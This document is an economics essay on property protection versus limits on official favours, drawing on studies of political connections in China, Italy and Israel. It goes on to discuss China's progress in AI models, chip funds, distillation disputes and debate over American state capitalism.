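"Strong law" can mean two things. It can protect what a firm owns, so that the firm keeps its patents, factories and profits even when someone powerful wants them. It can also limit what officials hand out, so that a minister cannot give a firm a licence or a tariff exemption unless a rule entitles the firm to it. Writers often merge the two, perhaps because countries that do one well tend to do the other well.

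American law is much better at protecting property than at limiting government favours. A company can sue when the government takes its property, as the raisin growers did, but it often struggles to show standing to challenge a benefit given to a rival. Apple's patents were safe in August 2025, but Tim Cook still had good reason to visit the White House about tariffs.

The same act can also be both protection and a favour. Sanmenxia's bauxite deal protected East Hope's investment, but at Chinalco's expense.

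### A firm with ten units of effort

A small model shows why the distinction matters. It is an illustration, not an estimate, and all of its numbers are invented.

A firm has 10 units of effort to split between research (r) and connections (c). Its payoff is

[L + (1 − L)c/10] · 20√r + D·c

The term 20√r is the value of the firm's research. Because of the square root, each extra unit of research adds less than the one before, so 1 unit is worth 20 and 4 units are worth 40. The part in square brackets is the share of that value the firm keeps. Legal protection, L, runs from 0 to 1, and a firm without connections keeps a share equal to L. Connections protect some of the rest. With L at 0.3 and 5 units of connections, for example, the firm keeps 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. D is the favour that each unit of connections brings, whether or not the firm invents anything.

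The table shows the firm's best choice in whole units.

| Situation | L | D | Connections | Research | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good courts, no favours | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 57 |
| Weak courts, no favours | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| Good courts, large favours | 0.9 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 76 |
| Weak courts, large favours | 0.3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 73 |

With good courts and no favours, the firm puts all its effort into research. With weak courts, it would keep only 30 percent of the value of its research, so doing the same would earn it just 19. Spending half its effort on connections instead raises its payoff to 29.

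Good courts are not enough to keep a firm focused on research if officials have large favours to give. Suppose the courts protect 90 percent of what the firm invents. When each unit of connections brings a favour worth 2, the firm does only research. At 4, it spends half its effort on connections, and at 6, it puts 8 units into connections and only 2 into research. The firm is then richer than it would be without the favours, so its shareholders have no reason to complain. Once favours are large, improving the courts barely changes the result.

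When courts are weak, connections raise the firm's payoff but cut its research from 10 units to 5, because the firm has no other use for its effort in the model. Connections can increase research only if the firm would otherwise have done something else. Suppose it could earn 25 by speculating in land. Without connections, research would earn it only 19, so it would buy land and do no research. With connections, research would earn it 29, so it would do 5 units.

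This might explain some of the awkward Chinese results. The companies Cheng and Li studied were already established inventors when their directors died. A connection could have helped such a company get started and later held it back. Studies limited to companies with established laboratories would not capture that early help.

The model also omits what politicians usually want in return for favours and counts only the firm's effort. *The Costs of Political Influence* (2011), which uses World Bank surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries, argues that favoured firms get an easier business environment but lose some of their freedom to fire workers. As a result, they may invest less and become less productive while still earning higher profits than other firms.

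### Connections as protection

Some evidence suggests that connections can protect research. *Political instability access to private debt and innovation investment* (2016) found that political instability in China did less damage to innovation when an entrepreneur had ties to party leaders, especially in technology-intensive industries. But those ties also made the entrepreneur more likely to get government money for innovation. Connected firms may therefore have kept up their research because they felt safe or because the government was paying for it.

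In *Do political connections matter for firm innovation?*, Krammer and Jiménez (2019) studied more than 9,000 firms in 30 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. They measured connections partly by how much time managers spent with officials. Connected firms were more likely to introduce radical innovations, but no more likely to make incremental improvements. This fits their view that connections mostly reduce uncertainty. A new kind of product may need a licence, a safety clearance and a ruling on how to tax it, whereas an improved version of an existing product probably already has its approvals. Connections helped less at firms that paid larger bribes.

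The causation could easily run the other way, because a manager with a radically new product has to spend time with officials to get it approved. The countries in the study also shared a communist past, so we can learn little from the results about what connections do where courts have been strong for generations.

Connections may protect firms in the United States as well. Companies disclose less about their research in states where officials are more corrupt, presumably to avoid attracting attention. According to UNSW BusinessThink, they reduced disclosure less if their chief executive was politically aligned with the party in power in the state. These companies seem to have felt safer with a political ally even though they had access to some of the world's best courts. The finding concerns disclosure and doesn't measure how much research companies do.

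Political connections are a poor substitute for courts, partly because they can disappear at the next election. Betz and Pond (2020) studied company ownership in 68 middle-income countries. They argue that when the political leadership changes, people with ties to the new leaders take over firms from those who have lost their ties, and their data fit this. They expect the effect to be strongest where a firm's assets are hard to move, since such a firm cannot escape a hostile government. Research that takes ten years to produce returns needs protection for that long, which few politicians can promise.

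### Government contracts in 122 countries

Nguyen and co-authors (2025) ran the broadest direct test of the hypothesis, using 103,883 observations from firms in 122 countries. Connected firms innovated more, but they could not detect that corruption changed the strength of this link. If connections helped research mainly where law was weak, the link should have been stronger in more corrupt countries.

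This evidence against the hypothesis may not be as strong as it looks, because the study counts a firm as connected if it holds a government contract or has tried to get one. A firm can bid in an open tender without knowing any officials, while East Hope's tie to Sanmenxia would have been valuable even if the city had never bought any aluminium. The study may therefore have counted many unconnected firms as connected and missed many firms with ties to powerful officials.

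Government contracts can also encourage innovation in ways unrelated to protection. A large order pays for development, and a firm with a good new product has more reason to bid. Both could happen whether a country's courts are good or bad.

Corruption is also an imperfect measure of the rule of law. In a corrupt country, officials may threaten firms more and have more to give away. The threats would make connections more useful for research, while the gifts would make them more of a distraction from it. Even if both effects were large, they could cancel out and leave no visible difference between corrupt and clean countries.

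*Political Connections and Government Contracting* found that contracts won through connections raised a firm's value in less developed countries and lowered it in more developed ones. This fits the hypothesis, but the study measured value to shareholders, not innovation.

### What connected firms get where corruption is high

The finance professor Mara Faccio has done much of the research on how political connections differ between countries. She counts a company as connected if a top executive or a shareholder with at least 10 percent of the votes is a member of parliament, a minister or close to a leading politician. This measures personal influence much better than a government contract does.

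*Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2006) found political connections in many of the 47 countries it examined. They were more common where corruption was higher and where foreign investors faced barriers, and less common where rules set more limits on officials. *Institutional Environment and Political Connections* found a similar pattern in 90 countries in 2019, with fewer connections where institutions were strong. Faccio also found more connections in countries with more transparent systems, but this may be because they are easier to detect there.

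*The Characteristics of Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2007) compared 458 connected companies with 15,733 others. The connected companies had an average market share of 18 percent, against 9.5 percent for the rest, and they relied more on debt, which suggests that banks lent to them more readily. After adjusting for differences such as size, industry and country, Faccio found that the connected companies' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' investment) was about 5 percentage points lower.

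These differences grew with corruption. Connected companies' reliance on debt exceeded other companies' by about 2 percentage points in the least corrupt country and about 11 in the most corrupt. Their advantage in market share also grew with corruption, while their profitability got worse.

This is good evidence that officials hand out larger favours where less constrains them. It fits less well with the idea that connections mainly protect promising firms from predators, because firms that used their connections to protect good ideas should have done better in corrupt countries, not worse. However, Faccio thinks the connected companies were probably weak to begin with. Her outcomes also don't include innovation, and a company that spends heavily on research can report low profits for years. She tried to rule out the possibility that owners of large companies have a better chance of entering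 politics, but her data cannot do so.

*Politically connected firms* (Faccio 2002), an earlier draft covering 42 countries, examined how share prices changed when a businessperson entered politics or a politician joined a company's board. The companies gained significant value in highly corrupt countries but none in countries with little corruption. This seems to conflict with the American studies, in which investors valued access to the White House. The difference may be partly because Faccio's definition of a connection leaves out campaign donations and meetings, which are how American companies often get access.

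Faccio's later work with John McConnell, *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* (2025), shows that courts are not the only limit on favours. It tracks the 20 largest firms in each country from 2000 to 2018. Connected firms were more than twice as likely as others to stay in the top 20, although they were no more profitable or productive. Akcigit and colleagues' Italian market leaders, with many politicians and few patents for their size, would fit this pattern.

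They also looked at a much longer period and found that 13.6 percent of the largest firms around 1910 were still among their country's largest in 2018. An earlier version of the research, *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms*, estimates that a political connection in 1910 raised a firm's chance of remaining in this group by 11.5 percentage points. To isolate the effect of connections better, they used Italian laws of 1943 and 1944 meant to cut ties to the fascist political apparatus. Firms that lost their connections because of these laws became much more likely to fall out of the top group.

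But connections preserved large firms mainly in countries that restricted both foreign trade and cross-border capital flows. Restricting only one was not enough. An official can deny a domestic rival a licence, but that does little to protect a connected firm if customers can buy from abroad and foreign investors can finance a challenger. Officials in a country with mediocre courts and open borders may therefore have less protection to offer than officials in a country with good courts and high barriers. This result shows how connections help incumbents stay large, but it doesn't measure how much research those incumbents do.

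### Better and worse provinces

Chinese provinces are easier to compare than countries because they share a ruling party and most of their laws. Boudreaux combined a 2012 World Bank survey of about 1,400 Chinese businesses with an index of each province's market institutions. Private firms had higher sales than state-owned firms in provinces with good institutions and lower sales in provinces with poor ones.

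So ties to the state seem to be worth more where institutions are weak. But sales are a poor guide to innovation, because an uncompetitive firm can sell a lot if the local government sends it customers. Only about 3 percent of the businesses, or roughly 42, belonged entirely to the state. Private firms can also have excellent connections, so the comparison does not clearly separate connected firms from unconnected ones.

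*Do political ties facilitate or inhibit firm innovation in China?* distinguishes two kinds of political connection, based on the structure of the Chinese state. "Lines" run from a central ministry down through its local offices, while "blocks" are the governments of particular areas. Among listed private companies, those whose executives had ties to a block innovated much less than others, especially in regions with less developed markets. Companies with ties to a line innovated more, especially in regions with more developed markets.

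This is nearly the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts, since neither kind of tie helped most where markets were weakest. The reason may be that the two kinds of tie bring different favours. A local government in a poorly developed market can shelter a company from competition, whereas a ministry might be better placed to provide technical information or research money. However, a test based on the quality of local courts could give a different result, because market development and court quality are different things.

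Liu and Liu (2024), in *Has Anti-corruption Efforts lowered Enterprises' Innovation Efficiency?*, found that more vigorous prosecution of officials was associated with greater innovation efficiency in Chinese provinces where corruption was high and lower efficiency where it was low. Using data on high-technology industries in 27 provinces from 2005 to 2014, they estimated efficiency as how much new-product revenue each province got from its research spending and staff. The pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if connections made up for weak law, since a crackdown on corruption should then hurt innovation most where corruption was worst.

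That would make sense if the crackdown mainly removed large favours, but the study is weak evidence. It has only 270 observations. It measures corruption by how many officials prosecutors charge, so a province can look corrupt because its prosecutors work hard. The efficiency estimates also rise by a similar amount each year in almost every province, which suggests that the method smoothed out the changes the study was meant to explain.

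Evidence from provinces and countries more strongly supports the claim that large favours protect weak firms than the claim that connections rescue research where courts are bad. Connections probably do rescue research at some firms, but nobody has shown that this happens often enough to outweigh the research that other firms give up, or never start because a connected rival blocks them.

### Reforming agencies and courts

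*Government reform and innovation performance in China* (Zhang and Rodríguez-Pose, 2025) examines whether improving institutions leads to more innovation, using a reform of the local agencies that license and supervise businesses. Between 2009 and 2016, many cities replaced these agencies with new ones that had simpler procedures and more autonomy. Shenzhen went first, and cut the average wait for an operating licence from nearly 23 days to 8.5.

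Patenting per person grew faster in the cities that reformed early, mainly in those that were already fairly innovative. This fits the Italian finding that red tape makes connections valuable, since a firm that can get a licence in a week has less need for connections in the licensing office. But the cities chose whether and when to reform. Shenzhen was a technology centre before the reform, and an ambitious city government probably did other things to attract inventive firms at the same time. The study also did not compare connected firms with unconnected ones, so it cannot show that connections mattered less after the reform.

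The effects of court reforms are even harder to isolate. Zhang and Rodríguez-Pose cite research by Donges and co-authors on the German regions that France occupied after its revolution, where better institutions led to more innovation in the long run. The occupiers introduced the French civil code, which strengthened property rights, and also attacked the guilds' privileges. Because these changes came together, we cannot tell whether better protection or fewer favours did more for inventors.

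A government can also rewrite its laws without changing how judges behave. China's constitution protects private property, for example, but that protection did little for Ant Group. The Israel Democracy Institute describes research that compared judges' formal independence with their independence in practice and found that only independence in practice was robustly linked to economic growth. A study that dated a court reform from the day the law passed could easily miss this difference.

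### A rich country with weakening courts

None of these studies covers a rich country whose legal limits on officials weaken while its leading industry is growing, which is the case that matters most for the United States. Such countries are rare. Hungary and Poland weakened their courts in the 2010s, but neither was a world leader in a new technology.

On 4 January 2023, the new government of Israel, which has a large technology industry, announced a plan to reduce the power of the courts. *The Short-Run Impact of the Judicial Overhaul on Israeli Financial Assets* (Spitzer, Ater and Raz, 2024) estimates the plan's effect by using American share prices to predict how Israeli assets would have performed without it. The two had moved together very closely in 2022. By September 2023 the shekel was about 20 percent weaker than predicted, and by early October Israeli shares had fallen about 25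 percent behind American ones.

Technology companies also reacted quickly. In a survey reported in Axios' *Judiciary fight chills Israel's startup-land* (2023), 68 percent of start-ups said they were taking legal and financial steps in response. Investors and entrepreneurs told Axios that more companies were setting up offices or incorporating abroad. The worked model leaves out the option of moving abroad. A firm that loses confidence in the courts can spend more on connections, but it can also leave, at least if its main assets are software and people. Leaving would be harder for a company that depends on enormous data centres.

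The Israeli case still does not settle the question. The government never fully carried out its plan, and war broke out in October 2023. By the end of 2025, Israeli shares had more than recovered what they lost in 2023. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the recovery mostly to Israel's improved military position and perhaps also to the plan's failure. Share prices show what investors feared, and two years would be too short to see much effect on inventions even if the courts had lost their power.

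Economists have therefore had to rely on forecasts. *The Economic Consequences of Democratic Backsliding Israel's Judicial Overhaul* (2023) used data from many countries to relate the quality of institutions to income, investment, innovation and corruption. It then estimated that if Israel's institutions declined as Hungary's and Poland's had, the damage to its economy would be between 9 and 45 percent. That range is too wide to be very useful, and the method may overstate the harm, because rich and inventive countries can better afford good institutions.

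The United States may eventually provide the missing case, but it will be hard to study. The federal government deals with every American AI developer, so researchers will have no unaffected group for comparison. The industry is growing so fast that research could keep increasing even if officials' favours were holding it back. Start-ups that never find investors will not appear in the data.

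## How has China advanced in AI with weaker legal limits on the state?

Chinese companies make AI models that are only a few months behind the best American ones, even though the state faces weaker legal limits in China. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and regulators stopped Ant's record share sale within ten days of a founder's speech. This makes China the hardest case for anyone who thinks official discretion harms innovation. If inventors and investors need protection from the state, few of them should be willing to spend years and billions of yuan on research there.

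### Three months or six

The leading Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. The gap between open and closed models therefore roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before an open model a closed model on public sale first matched its score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

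The 93 days include a month after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October. That was only 52 days after the American model reached that level. However, American developers may have stronger models they have not released.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai). It scored 160, about the same as the best closed models six to seven months earlier, while the leading models had since reached 171. They warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese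 models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

Test scores may somewhat overstate how capable the open models are. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models did fairly well.

The remaining gap may reflect China's limited computing capacity rather than its politics. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls explain a good part of that difference. China is doing well to lag by only a few months with about a seventh of the American capacity.

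### Convergence in AI patents

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI inventions from the wording of patents, and applied it to patents granted in the two countries up to 2023. In 2014, AI accounted for about 3 percent of the patents China granted and 15 percent of those the United States granted. By 2023 the shares were almost equal, at 20.5 percent in China and 21.2 percent in the United States. China granted 183,302 AI patents that year, nearly four times the American total of 48,197, and the two countries' patents were spread across similar fields.

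Raw counts of Chinese patents may be misleading because Chinese governments spent years paying companies to file them. To check whether the patents had value, Fang and colleagues looked at how share prices moved when listed companies received them. Investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries, which suggests that the Chinese ones were not filed only to collect subsidies. The average Chinese patent was still worth less than the average American one, and the test excluded unlisted companies.

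The study also measured how often each country's patents cite the other's, adjusted for the number available to cite. Chinese AI patents relied on American inventions more than other Chinese patents did, while American AI patents relied on Chinese inventions less than other American patents did. The imbalance was largest in algorithms and data-heavy fields and smaller in hardware. Citations were rising in both directions, so the two countries had not separated technologically by 2023. Fang and colleagues conclude that China would probably lose more than the United States if they did.

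These figures end before DeepSeek became famous, and patents are a poor guide to who leads in language models. IBM, for example, ranks near the top of almost every American category in the study, but few people would call it a leading AI developer today.

### What police cameras did for facial recognition

The Chinese state's freedom from legal limits seems to have directly helped companies that make facial-recognition software. This software learns from enormous numbers of facial images, and Chinese police have more of these than anyone else. When a police force hires a company to analyse its video, the company can use that video to train its software. For example, a 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

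In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether this access also helped companies make products for private customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the official register of new software. The police presumably hire better firms, and a contract also brings money, prestige and contacts, so the researchers looked only at firms with police contracts. They compared those whose first contract was in a place with many high-resolution cameras per resident with those whose first contract was in a place with few.

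Over the next three years, the firms in places with many cameras released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2 percent on their level before the contract, and 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9 percent. Yang's explanation, in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), is that a firm can use the same algorithm for both, for example to track a suspect between street cameras or a shopper around a store.

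The firms that won contracts in camera-rich places were older and had more capital, which is a reason for caution. But the two groups had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts, and controlling for the firms' size, age and earlier output barely changed the result. A more serious weakness is that the method for sorting software by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time. The researchers also mostly counted products without judging their importance.

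The study shows that a government can speed up innovation by sharing data that it has because the law restrains it so little. A government bound by strong privacy law could not so easily give firms street video of its citizens. Because the study isolates the value of the data, it is not evidence that connections to the police help a firm innovate.

*AI-tocracy*, a later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had accumulated more of this software. Companies whose first police contract for this software came from a place with recent unrest produced about 10 more products within two years, an increase of 48.6 percent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that other firms in the industry lost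 out.

This suggests that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, an unwelcome finding for people who hope autocracies must choose between control and technology. But Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions, and they do not argue that Chinese AI owes its success mainly to repression.

### Why language models are different

Police video is of little use for training a language model to write code. Language models learn mainly from text, much of it on the public internet or in books, so the Chinese state has no comparable stock of material that American developers lack. It could offer court files or medical records, but these would be a much smaller advantage than a near-monopoly on street video.

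The state's wish for control also affects chatbots differently from facial recognition. Police and shopkeepers both want software that recognises faces accurately. Chatbot users want accurate answers, but Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Developers must therefore spend effort making their models avoid certain subjects, which no customer pays extra for. This may do little harm to a model's other abilities, since a model can avoid questions about Tiananmen Square and still be excellent at mathematics.

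Government contracts could still help language models. A general-purpose model can serve a ministry and a retailer equally well, so the contracts might help pay for a model that private customers then use. The facial-recognition data end in 2019 and do not show whether this has happened.

### Talent, rivalry and American models

China's supply of researchers is one obvious explanation for its progress in language models. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that about 47 percent of the top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many then left, mostly for the United States, but a growing share stayed. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work. The state deserves credit for this supply because it runs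 the universities, but educating engineers does not require giving officials power over particular companies.

Competition has also helped China advance. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls their frontier "brutally competitive", with far more companies than the closed market. Private money helped to create this rivalry. The Wire China reports that Alibaba has invested in most of China's leading AI developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly by giving them credit for its cloud computing services. Cities have invested too, and three of them put money into Zhipu within a few weeks. A city can keep a local developer in business with cheap offices and capital, but it cannot stop people from downloading a better model from elsewhere. The same limit on favouritism let Wuhu's carmaker challenge Shanghai's, and it is tighter for software, which needs no licence from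 another city.

Chinese developers have also had a great deal of published work to learn from. Google researchers published the basic design of modern language models in 2017, and Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models to researchers in 2023. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals also publish much of their work, so an advance at one company soon reaches the others.

A more contentious explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not deliberately used OpenAI's answers, though web pages it collected may have contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek accounted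 for about 150,000 of these exchanges and MiniMax for most of the rest.

Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is about whether these companies broke the American developers' terms of use, and how much they gained from distilling those developers' models. They probably gained something, since a stronger model's worked answers are a cheap source of good training material. But a company still needs its own engineers, chips and methods to build a competitive model from those answers, and DeepSeek's published work contains real advances in training models at low cost. Outsiders cannot tell how many months of progress the companies gained from the copied answers.

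Distillation fits the pattern in the measurements, because a developer that learns from another's product can follow closely but will find it hard to get ahead. In Raschka's comparison of releases since 2024, the gap at launch shrank from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 to 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

Ranking these explanations would be rash, but talent, competition and published research would help a country with strong courts at least as much as they have helped China.

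### DeepSeek before the state invested

DeepSeek's early history does little to support the case for state investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money from High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Liang set up DeepSeek the following year with the hedge fund's money. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

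Beijing did not particularly favour hedge funds, and in 2024 regulators tightened the rules for computer-driven trading after share prices fell. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. The national AI fund began that same month and did not buy any DeepSeek shares until well over a year later. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and the following month he attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs. Like the firms in the earlier studies, DeepSeek succeeded before it gained political connections.

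DeepSeek's history shows that a Chinese company could become a leading AI company without a state shareholder if its founder already owned a profitable hedge fund, an advantage most founders lack. This does not mean that state money would have ruined DeepSeek. Zhipu took money from several cities and made the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

### Chip funds, start-ups and the way out

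The state tried much harder to build a chip industry, with mixed results. Its national semiconductor fund started in 2014 and raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase. In 2022 corruption investigators detained the fund's head, Ding Wenwu, and several people connected with the firm that managed its money. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group the fund had supported, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave the group's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

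Local governments wasted money as well. HSMC, a company whose founders had no experience of making chips, persuaded a district of Wuhan to back a chip factory with a planned cost of about 128 billion yuan. The company bought one advanced machine for printing circuits, then mortgaged it to a bank unused. It collapsed before it produced any chips for sale.

The national fund also invested in SMIC and YMTC, which became serious manufacturers, so the effort was not a complete failure. American restrictions on equipment have made chipmaking harder. Still, more than a decade after the fund began, Chinese AI developers have many good engineers but not enough good chips, even though the state spent most heavily on chips.

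The campaign against internet companies in 2020 and 2021 also hurt start-ups, though that harm is harder to see. Venture investment in Chinese start-ups fell by roughly half between 2021 and 2023. The Financial Times reported in 2024, using figures from the data company IT Juzi, that the number of new start-ups had fallen from about 51,000 in 2018 to about 1,200 in 2023. That drop looks exaggerated, because young companies can take years to appear in such databases. The decline in start-ups also began before the campaign, and Covid lockdowns, higher American interest rates and American limits on investing in China all contributed. But the campaign surely made things worse, because investors learned from it that officials could cancel the share sale that was supposed to repay them.

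DeepSeek avoided this problem because its founder's hedge fund financed it, so it needed no outside investors. A founder with an equally good idea but no hedge fund might not have found anyone to fund it.

People who succeed in Chinese AI may find it hard to leave the country. In early 2025, newspapers reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. The clearest case is Manus, an AI agent company that had Chinese founders and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. Chinese authorities opened a review, reportedly stopped two founders from leaving China, and prohibited the sale in April 2026.

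Beijing had security reasons for this, much as Washington has for its export controls, and American officials also block foreign takeovers. But the company had already moved abroad, so the founders could reasonably have thought the sale was outside Beijing's reach. Such controls keep talent and technology in China for now, but they also give ambitious founders a reason to move abroad earlier, before their companies have anything Beijing would want to keep.

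### Corruption that builds and corruption that steals

To explain how China grew so fast despite so much corruption, Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *China's Gilded Age* (2020) that different kinds of corruption affect an economy very differently. Some officials steal, either on a small scale, such as a policeman extorting a shopkeeper, or on a large one, such as a minister emptying a public fund. Others sell favors. Ang uses "speed money" for small bribes, such as those paid to a clerk to process a permit faster, and "access money" for large rewards paid to powerful officials for valuable privileges, such as cheap land or a protected market.

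Ang argues that China brought theft by officials under control from around 2000 while access money flourished. Officials who steal from businesses discourage investment, but those who sell access earn more when the buyer's business grows, so they have a reason to promote construction and investment. East Hope's owner similarly observed that corrupt officials want achievements. Ang compares access money to steroids because it produces fast growth with serious side effects, including inequality, debt and too much investment in whatever officials can sell.

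This explains property and aluminium better than it explains AI, because officials can sell land to a property developer but can't sell the knowledge of how to train a better model. AI developers still need other things from officials, so they could pay access money, but no good evidence shows how much.

The distinction is more useful for the chip funds. Officials controlled large sums for projects that would take years to succeed or fail, and few outsiders could tell a promising factory from a hopeless one. An official or manager could therefore profit even if the business never grew, which made access money and theft hard to tell apart. AI developers are tested sooner, because anyone can try a new model on the day it is released.

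### Following and leading

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that countries whose rulers can seize what others build may grow for a while by adopting foreign technology, but will not sustain innovation of their own. China has refuted a cruder version of this argument, that nobody does serious private research without courts that can restrain the government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spent a fortune on research that might have produced nothing, even though no Chinese court could have protected him from a hostile ministry.

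Beraja and colleagues note that undemocratic governments have reached the frontier before, for instance in Soviet aerospace and in the chemical industry of imperial Germany. They argue that rulers support innovation when it strengthens them, and that this interest can also make a ruler's promise not to seize a company more believable. An AI developer in China may therefore have real protection without enforceable rights. But this protection lasts only as long as the ruler's interest. Ant was also a source of national pride, yet regulators halted its public offering in the autumn of 2020.

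China's progress is compatible with studies finding that political connections hold some firms back. Those studies compare firms within a country, and a country with many engineers and fierce competition can advance quickly even if official favours slow it down. Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would be if the Ant listing had gone ahead or HSMC's money had gone to a company able to make chips. It is also unclear whether Chinese developers could lead without American models to follow.

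DeepSeek may become a better test now that the state is one of its owners. It did its early work as a hedge fund's side project that few officials had noticed.

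## Is the United States becoming like China?

In 2026 a Chinese state fund bought shares in DeepSeek while American officials were discussing a stake in OpenAI. This similarity alone is weak evidence that the two economies are converging, because governments own shares for many reasons and under very different limits. People who argue that they are converging mostly rely on other evidence.

### The case for convergence

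The best-known version of the claim that the United States is becoming like China comes from Greg Ip, the chief economics commentator at the Wall Street Journal. In *The U.S. Marches Toward State Capitalism With American Characteristics* (2025), Ip argues that America's economy is becoming like China's, although people once expected the reverse. He uses "state capitalism" to mean a system in which the state guides the decisions of nominally private companies. His examples include the government's golden share in U.S. Steel and $1.5 trillion of investment that trading partners promised and Trump planned to direct personally.

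Ip's column appeared eleven days before the government bought a stake in Intel, so its claim did not depend on that purchase. Ip argued that the United States was moving in China's direction, but wrote that it had not gone as far as China, or even as far as milder cases such as Russia and Brazil.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in *Joseph Stiglitz considers the long-run political and economic costs*, goes further and puts the United States "on the same path as Russia and China". Writing soon after the government banned exports of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, he compares the ban with Beijing's treatment of Jack Ma. Both cases began with a company that had publicly disagreed with officials. But the American government lifted its restrictions within weeks, and Anthropic won a ruling against the wider ban on its products, while Ma gave up control of his company, Ant.

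Stiglitz has long wanted more industrial policy, provided that officials run it through impersonal and transparent procedures. But he complains that companies now get ahead by flattering the president.

Curtis Milhaupt, a law professor at Stanford, is more worried about the legal basis of these deals. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025), which he helped write, argues that law is a crucial feature of American capitalism. It rejects as a false dichotomy the contrast that the analyst Dan Wang draws in *Breakneck* between China, a country of engineers who build things, and America, a country of lawyers who stop them. It adds that Americans had similar worries about Japan forty years ago. If the article is right about law, a government that ignores legal limits to compete with China gives up one of its own advantages.

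Dalibor Rohac of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects the change to outlast Trump. In Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*, he argues that industrial policy returned under Biden and that a Democratic president could easily find uses for the same tools. He also doubts that voters should tolerate so much private power in companies such as SpaceX, which runs a satellite network on which the Pentagon increasingly depends. He wants durable rules and impartial antitrust enforcement, but admits that these will be hard to get in current American politics.

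### Other diagnoses

Dan Wang accepts that Washington is intervening more but thinks it lacks the discipline of the Chinese system. China's national chip fund has pursued roughly the same goal since 2014, while the Trump administration reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip within months and then cleared one that Persuasion describes as roughly six times as powerful. Still, Chinese discipline has limits. A district of Wuhan, for example, backed a chip factory run by people who had never made chips.

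Angela Huyue Zhang sees different strategies behind American and Chinese government stakes in AI firms. The American proposals aim to share AI's profits with citizens, while she thinks China's fund invested in DeepSeek to coordinate the company with the country's chipmakers. In The Wire China, she argues that the Chinese fund more closely resembles Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which have invested heavily in AI developers. She warns that the United States could adopt an old-fashioned state capitalism just as China moves on to something more sophisticated. Her distinction helps in judging whether a stake will achieve its aim, but it matters less for the risk of favouritism, because officials who bought shares for the public's benefit can still favour the company.

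Scott Lincicome calls the system "state corporatism" rather than "state capitalism" because he doesn't consider it capitalism. Lincicome (2026) argues in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism* that companies could decline earlier subsidies, whereas the new deals have often followed threats. These deals also give the government an open-ended interest in a single company, without an emergency to justify it.

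He may draw the line too sharply. He cites a 2024 study of the 2009 stimulus programme, which found that politically connected firms were more likely than other firms to win grants but created fewer jobs. Favouritism can evidently affect programmes that give out money at arm's length too, so the difference is partly one of degree.

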